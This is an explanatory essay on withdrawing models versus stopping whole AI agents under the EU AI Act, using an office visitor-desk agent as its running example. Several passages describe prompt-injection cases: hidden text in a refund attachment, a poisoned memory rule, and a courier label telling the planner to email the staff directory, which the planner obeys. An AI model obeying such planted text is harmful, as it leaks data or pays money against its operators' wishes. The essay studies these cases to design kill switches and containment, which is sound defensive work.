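Article 20 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

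The Act defines "withdraw" and "recall" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching new customers, so a faulty agent that is only withdrawn keeps running wherever it is already installed. Recalling a system means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

Article 20 doesn't mention the models inside a system, and compliance depends on the system as a whole. A provider could choose to comply by removing one faulty model, provided the rest of the agent then met the requirements.

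Removing a model from a high-risk system can require a new assessment under the Act. This happens if the removal is a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change can become the provider in law and take on the provider's duties.

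This gives providers a reason to include reduced configurations in the first assessment. If the provider of a recruitment agent has already assessed it without its video model, turning that model off later is a planned change. Otherwise, turning it off could trigger a new assessment while the provider is trying to fix a fault quickly.

Other duties for high-risk systems also apply to the system as a whole. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think using it presents a serious enough risk, even when they follow its instructions. Neither article requires a separate switch for each model.

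The visitor desk would probably not be high-risk in its basic form, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include greeting people or passing on messages. Adding a function that identifies visitors from a distance, without their active involvement, could make it high-risk, and removing that function could reverse the change. Selective revocation may therefore alter which rules apply to the agent as well as what it can do.

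### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Article 93 is the closest European counterpart to the order against Fable 5. It lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that doesn't comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

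A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different systems. The visitor desk's planner would normally qualify. A speech recogniser that only transcribes would not, nor would an embedding model or a safety classifier that does one job. The vision model might qualify, depending on how much it can do besides describing images.

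The Commission could therefore use Article 93 against the desk's planner but not against most of its other models. For those, an authority would have to use the rules on systems or prohibited uses, or another law such as data protection law.

A withdrawal under Article 93 would be selective for the model's provider, which could keep selling its other models. But an agent that used the withdrawn model as its only planner would lose almost all its capabilities.

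To recall a model it hosts, a provider can cut off every caller at once, as Anthropic did. If people have downloaded the weights, the provider can only ask them to delete their copies.

### Banning a use that spans several models

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data (data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice). But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data, and its explanation of the ban also refers to such inferences.

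Imagine that a company wants the visitor desk to report whether the receptionist beside it is angry. The planner (P) could send a camera frame to the vision model (V) or use its own image input (I). If the company adds a model that judges tone of voice (T), the planner could use that instead. In the notation of the earlier examples, the prohibited function is:

infer anger = P ∧ (V ∨ I ∨ T)

The minimal cut sets are {P} and {V, I, T}. Removing the vision model would leave two routes, so an order against "the facial analysis model" would not end the function. Removing V, I and T would end it, but would also prevent the desk from doing the lawful task of describing parcels.

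The Act prohibits the use but doesn't require the company to remove any of the models, so the vision model may continue to read courier labels. The company can simply disconnect the tone-of-voice model, because the desk has no other use for it. The planner and the vision model are harder to deal with, because both have lawful uses and either may answer if a manager asks about someone's mood.

One model's output can also be lawful while another model's inference from it is prohibited. Under Recital 18, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Detecting physical states such as pain and tiredness isn't emotion recognition either. The vision model and its caption that the receptionist is frowning could be lawful by themselves, but if the planner then records that she is angry, the agent has made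 the prohibited inference.

Neither blocking the vision model nor keeping a list of approved models can make that distinction. The company needs to check what people ask the agent to do and what the planner writes, including what it stores in memory. Such a check may still miss an inference that affects a decision without appearing in the text, for example if the planner gives fewer shifts to an employee described as "frowning".

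The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data. If the receptionist types "I'm furious about this", the planner can infer anger from her words alone, which the definition does not cover. The ban is therefore another reason to choose a separate speech recogniser, which outputs only text, instead of an audio encoder.

The same function can also be lawful for one person and prohibited for another. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, and a visitor to an office may not have the same protection as the people employed there. The desk's camera can capture both at once. Unless the company can reliably exclude its own staff from the analysis, it is safer to withdraw the function for everyone.

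## The case for control of each model and the case for governing the whole agent

A company that must stop the AI agent at its visitor desk from inferring that visitors are angry could withdraw one of the agent's models, forbid the inference, or shut down the whole agent. People disagree about which should be the normal response. Some want to be able to turn off each model separately, others want to approve and stop the agent as a whole, and others want to set permissions for actions and data, whichever model is involved.

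### A switch for each model

The argument for selective revocation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fault, an expired licence or a legal order often concerns one model in an agent.
2. Stopping the whole agent also removes functions that have nothing to do with the problem, and some of those functions protect people.
3. People hesitate to use a switch that costs a lot, so they use it late, and the harm continues in the meantime.
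4. Withdrawing one model usually costs less than stopping the agent.
5. Therefore, an operator should have a switch that removes the faulty model and leaves the rest in service.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that the operator knows which model is at fault and that withdrawing it would end the harm without causing another. Most of the dispute is about these assumptions.

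Orders against single models occur, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but it is hard to say how often a problem lies in one model. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and sorted the reported responses. One of its categories includes removing a feature, withdrawing a model and suspending a whole service, so a count of that category can't show how often a single model was at fault.

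Shutting down a whole agent can disrupt the work that depends on it. *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch* (Olivier, 2026) describes a hospital agent that handles patient referrals. If staff shut it down because it behaves oddly, the referrals stop moving, and the hospital has a second incident. Olivier proposes reducing the agent's access in steps instead, for example by making patient data read-only or requiring human approval for large transactions. The article promotes a product that controls agents' permissions, but the hospital example doesn't depend on that product.

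*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, warns that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. In one hypothetical case, a company limits how often customers can call a model that people have misused, but exempts safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it approved beforehand.

The framework also explains why a company might delay using an off switch when doing so would be expensive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. A company whose model supports thousands of products has more to lose and may wait longer. This prediction is based on incentives, and the two early withdrawals don't test it.

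An operator can also make people less hesitant to stop an agent, even without a separate switch for each model. Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord that pauses production, even though a pause is expensive. An operator could likewise decide in advance who may stop the agent and promise not to punish them for a false alarm.

If withdrawing one model is easy, an operator may do it to avoid a full stop that is necessary. The best protection is to set a deadline, say ten minutes, and stop the whole agent if tests haven't confirmed by then that the harm has ended.

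### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a component should have no more access than its task needs. It is a reason for separate controls even when nothing has gone wrong. The visitor desk's speech recogniser needs the microphone but not the calendar, and the vision model needs camera frames but doesn't need to send messages. If each model has only the access it needs, an attacker who takes over the vision model can still mislead the planner about a parcel but can't message anyone directly.

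One objection is that nobody can predict what an agent will need. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that agents select tools and request permissions in ways nobody specified at deployment. An operator can respond by granting access one task at a time and letting it expire. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also recommend reviewing access each time one agent delegates work to another.

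Another objection is that people won't set the limits carefully. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that users overwhelmed by permission prompts often grant too much. Four of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Separate prompts for six models would make the overload worse. The operator should therefore set most of the limits and ask visitors only about choices that are theirs to make, such as whether the camera may run.

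Least privilege doesn't always favour controlling each model separately. The desk's planner is a single model that both looks up appointments and explains the delivery rules, but it needs the calendar only to look up appointments.

### Control of the whole agent

The argument for agent-level governance also has four premises:

1. An agent can cause harm through a combination of components or a sequence of steps, even if every component works as intended.
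2. Someone has to answer for what the deployed agent does, whichever component contributed.
3. Withdrawing one component can create a configuration that nobody has tested.
4. In an emergency, people can verify one stop more easily than several partial ones.
5. Therefore, people should approve, monitor and stop the agent as a whole.

### Harm from combinations

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no part failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such accidents come from interactions between parts, including the people who operate the system. Testing each component is still necessary, but it can't establish that the system is safe.

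One cited example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. But that record was poor evidence of how the subsystem would perform in the 737 MAX, where it had important differences that pilots didn't know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar point about agents. Let A be the set of capabilities an agent starts with, and cl(A) the set of everything it can do by combining them. The agent is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability. Suppose that reading confidential files (r) and sending email (s) together make a leak (f) possible:

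{r, s} → f

An agent with only r or only s can't leak a file by email, but an agent with both can. An inspector who approved each tool separately would miss this danger.

Steps that need several capabilities at once are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using tasks. But these were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often combining capabilities causes harm.

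The proof is a good reason to examine the whole agent before approving it, because an operator has to study all of it to find the route to the leak. It is a weaker reason to stop the whole agent, because the operator can prevent the leak by switching off either r or s. In cut-set terms, r ∧ s is a route to the forbidden capability, and each tool by itself is a cut set.

### Harm from sequences

The order of an agent's steps can also matter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that access rules usually allow or forbid a kind of action regardless of what the agent did earlier. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can therefore send an email straight after reading confidential data. Forbidding all email would prevent this, but it would also block harmless messages.

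The paper proposes a check outside the agent that runs before each step. The check uses the agent's identity, its actions so far, its proposed next step and the current state of the organisation to estimate the probability that the step would break a policy. At the visitor desk, such a check could let the planner read the day's appointments and message visitors, but block a message that contains another visitor's appointment. The proposal is a framework, without experimental results.

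Such a check is still needed when a person must approve important actions, because a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can review properly, and the violation may have happened several steps before the request.

Sequences of actions also create a problem for agent-level governance, because governance sometimes has to cover more than one agent. Suppose a bank has an advisory agent and a trading agent, and its rules forbid certain information from passing between them. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's reply may contain related information that the advisory agent shouldn't hold alongside the deal data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so the bank has to monitor both together.

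### When perception, reasoning, action and memory interact

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that agents need more than model governance because their perception, reasoning, action and memory affect one another. In an invented example, three agents handle complaints to a state revenue department. An intake agent reads each complaint, a department agent checks the records and drafts a response, and an action agent can pay refunds of up to 5,000 rupees.

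One complaint arrives with a scanned attachment containing an instruction to issue a refund, in text that the model can read but a person can't see. The intake agent summarises the attachment accurately. The department agent treats the summary as part of the file and sends the action agent a payment request. All three models have worked as designed, so an operator looking for a faulty model to withdraw wouldn't find one.

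The damage can persist in an agent's memory. An attachment might lead the agent to store a false rule, for instance that refunds of a certain type don't need review. The agent would then apply the rule to later complaints. Replacing its language model wouldn't help, because the new model would read the same memory.

Darapaneni and colleagues respond by applying least privilege to every handoff, so an agent can pass on only the authority it holds. The department agent has no right to pay refunds, so it can't give the action agent permission to pay one. This blocks the refund even if no software recognises the attack.

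They also calculate what this rule could achieve. Suppose a task passes through k handoffs, and at each one there is a probability ε that the request goes beyond the sender's authority. If nothing blocks such requests, the probability that the final action is unauthorised is:

P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 8%, P is 8% after one handoff and 48.7% after eight. If each handoff blocks 95% of excessive requests, P after eight handoffs falls to 3.16%. A final check that blocks 90% of the rest reduces P to 0.32%.

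These rates are illustrative, not measured. The formula also assumes that the handoffs are independent, which is false if one attacker controls what enters the chain. The controls don't help when an agent misinterprets its goal but stays within its authority. In the same example, the probability of that error is 34% after eight handoffs, with or without the controls.

### Is safety a property of a model?

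A phishing email can have the same text as an honest one, because the harmful part is often the web page it links to. The model that writes the email doesn't normally receive that page, so it can't tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use this example to argue that most safety questions make sense only in a particular setting. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

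*AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives a simpler example, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", no matter how capable the model inside it is. The system is safe because the engineer restricted its output.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule doesn't help. The removable virology module that Roland and colleagues tested is an example of a measure in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and hidden instructions.

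Each position corresponds to a tradition in safety research. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on what a model might do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb, and "downstream" for work that assesses a system in the setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't establish whether a switch should act on individual models or on the whole agent. The danger from a flaw in the vision model may depend on the agent around it, but the operator can still respond by withdrawing that model. The argument also doesn't clearly favour governing the whole agent, because an email scanner is outside both the agent and the model.

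### Responsibility for the deployed agent

If the visitor desk gives someone dangerous directions, that person shouldn't have to find out which of six models was responsible. The EU's AI Act similarly places its high-risk duties on those who provide or deploy the whole system. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety work focused on components can shift responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the tools.

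However, a company can be responsible for a whole agent without having to switch all of it off. A hospital is responsible for an entire operation but can still replace one faulty instrument. Similarly, the deployer can be responsible for everything the desk does and withdraw only its vision model.

Legal responsibility is less settled. Under ordinary agency law, people are bound by the authorized acts of their agents. But Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a language model has no legal personality and can't consent to act for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their position makes liability harder to assign. If safety were a property of models, a developer could be liable when its safety guarantee failed and not otherwise.

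Separate switches can make it less clear who should act. If the vendor, the security team and the building manager can all withdraw the vision model, each may wait for the others. The deployer should therefore name one person who must stop the agent if nobody else has acted in time.

### Untested configurations and the single stop

Another of Spera's proofs partly addresses the objection about untested configurations. If B is a subset of A, then cl(B) is a subset of cl(A), so removing capabilities can't let the agent reach anything new. Every reduced version of a safe agent would then be safe.

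The proof assumes that components only add capabilities, but the safety classifier can block them. It also covers only what the agent can reach, not how well it works, so it doesn't rule out invented descriptions of parcels. The operator still has to test the reduced agent, or switch to a configuration that has already passed.

*Deployment Corrections* notes that nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts have emergency stops because continued operation could be catastrophic. A single stop has a clearer advantage here because it is easier to verify. An operator who stops the whole visitor desk only has to confirm that nothing is still running, while one who withdraws only the vision model has to confirm that the model is off, that no other component has taken over its work and that the remaining agent is safe.

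But a whole agent can also be hard to stop, because work it has already handed off can continue, as Stanford Law School observes. Callahan's *Kill Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that blocking access to models may leave a script running.

A single button therefore has to trigger several different stops. It is simpler for the person who presses it, but the operator can easily verify that everything has stopped only with a record of every helper agent, queue and credential.

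### Permissions for actions and data

The third view is that permissions should attach to actions or data, whichever model is involved. If a visitor refuses the camera, the desk would mark that visitor's images as forbidden, and every component would have to reject them. The rule would cover the planner's own image input and the outside text-reading service as well as the vision model, and it would still apply after the operator replaced a model.

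Some systems do this by labelling each piece of data, for example as "private", and preventing private data from reaching tools cleared only for public data. Permissions can also cover inferences. Darapaneni and colleagues would let an agent classify and summarise information about a person but not infer protected attributes. This approach suits the ban on inferring employees' emotions better than a list of approved models does.

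Some problems require withdrawing the model itself, because controls on actions or data can't solve them. If a flaw in the vision model lets an attacker take over the computer that runs it, a picture the desk is allowed to process could carry the attack. The model's licence could also expire, even if every use of the model remains harmless.

Every caption and summary made from the data must also keep the data's labels, and the check may miss an inference that never appears in a model's output.

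Existing systems are still limited. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and found that none fully achieved all three of their criteria: little effort from users, formally defined rules, and enforcement that always gives the same result in the same situation. They also couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls.

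### Four faults compared

The table applies the options to the visitor desk. The last column gives the best first response.

| Problem | Withdraw one model | Stop the whole agent | Restrict actions or data | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed vision model | Removes the flaw if the operator finds every copy | Also works, but ends speech and typed help | May leave the flawed model running | Withdraw the model |
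| Privacy complaint about images | Another component may process the images | Stops new processing if the camera also stops, but leaves stored images | Covers every component if the labels work | Block the images and delete stored ones |
| Hijacked planner | Stops the planner, but queued work and poisoned memory remain | Ends the attack if it includes queues and helper agents | Limits the damage, but the attacker keeps any permitted access | Stop the whole agent |
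| Unknown cause | Works only if the operator guesses correctly | Gives people time to investigate | Helps if the limits happen to cover the cause | Stop the agent, unless stopping is more dangerous |

When a vision model is flawed, the operator has to find both the original file and its derivatives, including compressed copies and adapters. Zentera, a security vendor, recommends searching a registry for the model's hash and every known derivative. The operator then blocks the affected agents from using the model, enforcing the block from outside the agents, and preserves the logs before rebuilding anything. Agents that use other models keep working. If the logs suggest that an attacker has already exploited the flaw, the operator should treat the case as a hijacking.

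Some agents can already stop collecting images where privacy matters. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes watch mode, a control in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent. These agents normally take regular screenshots, but in places with sensitive information, such as financial websites, watch mode stops the screenshots and requires the user to supervise. It depends on the software recognising those places, and the user may not pay attention.

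When a regulator makes the complaint, the response may have to be much broader. After Italy's 2023 order, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. Popchanovska and colleagues classify this as a limit on use because it restricted a location rather than a feature.

The case for stopping the whole agent is clearest when its planner is hijacked. Suppose a courier label contains tiny text telling the planner to email the staff directory to an outside address. The vision model reads the label correctly, and the planner obeys it. Withdrawing the vision model would keep the agent from reading another such label, but the planner may already have stored the instruction or passed it on. The operator should stop the whole agent, revoke its credentials, cancel queued work and keep the memory for investigation. Someone has to remove any stored instruction before the agent restarts.

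When the cause is unknown, the choice depends on how sure the operator is. Let p be the probability that withdrawing the suspected model ends the harm. Let H be the cost if the harm continues, L the cost of stopping the whole agent and l the cost of withdrawing only that model. The partial withdrawal has the lower expected cost when:

l + (1 − p)H < L

Suppose a day without the desk would cost €1,000, a day without vision would cost €100, and a continuing fault would cost €10,000. The partial withdrawal is better only if p is above 0.91, so an operator who is 80% sure should stop the whole desk.

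The answer reverses if stopping is dangerous. A hospital agent that passes on urgent alerts may have a very high L, because a full stop could leave patients without help. Its operator should switch to a small configuration that staff have already tested and have people take over the remaining work, instead of guessing which model to withdraw.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The values p, H, L and l help separate factual disagreements from other kinds. One factual question is whether withdrawing the vision model will end the harm, which tests can help answer. Others are how often incidents come from one model, how long each kind of stop takes to verify and whether expensive switches delay action. Companies could collect much of this evidence by recording which component was at fault in each incident and timing both kinds of stop in rehearsals.

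Weighing the drawbacks is partly a question of values. A deaf visitor who relies on the desk's screen may lose more when the whole agent stops than a visitor who can speak to the receptionist. Someone who objects to the camera may think that processing a face without consent is wrong even if nobody is measurably harmed, and an operator who assigns a weight to that objection has already made a moral choice.

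People can also agree on the numbers but disagree about the decision rule, and better data on p won't settle that dispute. One operator may accept a small chance of a serious accident because the expected cost is low. Another may refuse any option that leaves such a chance, especially if visitors would bear the risk while the company got the benefit.

### Layered control

An operator can combine several controls. The visitor desk could have a switch for each model, rules for data and actions, and, above these, a switch that stops the whole agent. Callahan proposes a similar hierarchy, from stopping one running agent to disabling a tool or a model, with a global stop as the last resort.

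Layered control resolves much of the practical dispute because the two sides are often addressing different problems. The deployer can approve and monitor the agent as a whole to account for combinations and sequences, and also withdraw an individual model with a known fault. The deployer can require a full stop whenever the cause is unclear or the partial withdrawal fails its test.

More layers don't guarantee more safety, however. The Swiss cheese model, a common picture of safety, represents each safeguard as a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for assuming that failures are random. If the desk's model switch, data rules and full stop all depend on the same identity service, one failure there could disable all three.

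The layers also need protection. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the system that controls a company's agents as the company's most valuable target for attackers, because whoever takes it over controls the authority of every agent. They recommend that several people approve each policy change. That makes a takeover harder but could delay an emergency stop, so a company might let one person stop an agent and require two to restart it.

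Layered control can't separate functions that the agent's design combines in one model. If a network such as Gemma 4 12B both plans and processes images, a fault in its shared weights requires revoking the whole model.

Control of each model does not settle whose decision should prevail when the parties who can revoke a model disagree. A vendor may want to withdraw a flawed model at once, while a hospital wants to keep it until a replacement is ready because patients depend on it. A contract can give one of them the final decision, but they first have to agree whose risk matters more.
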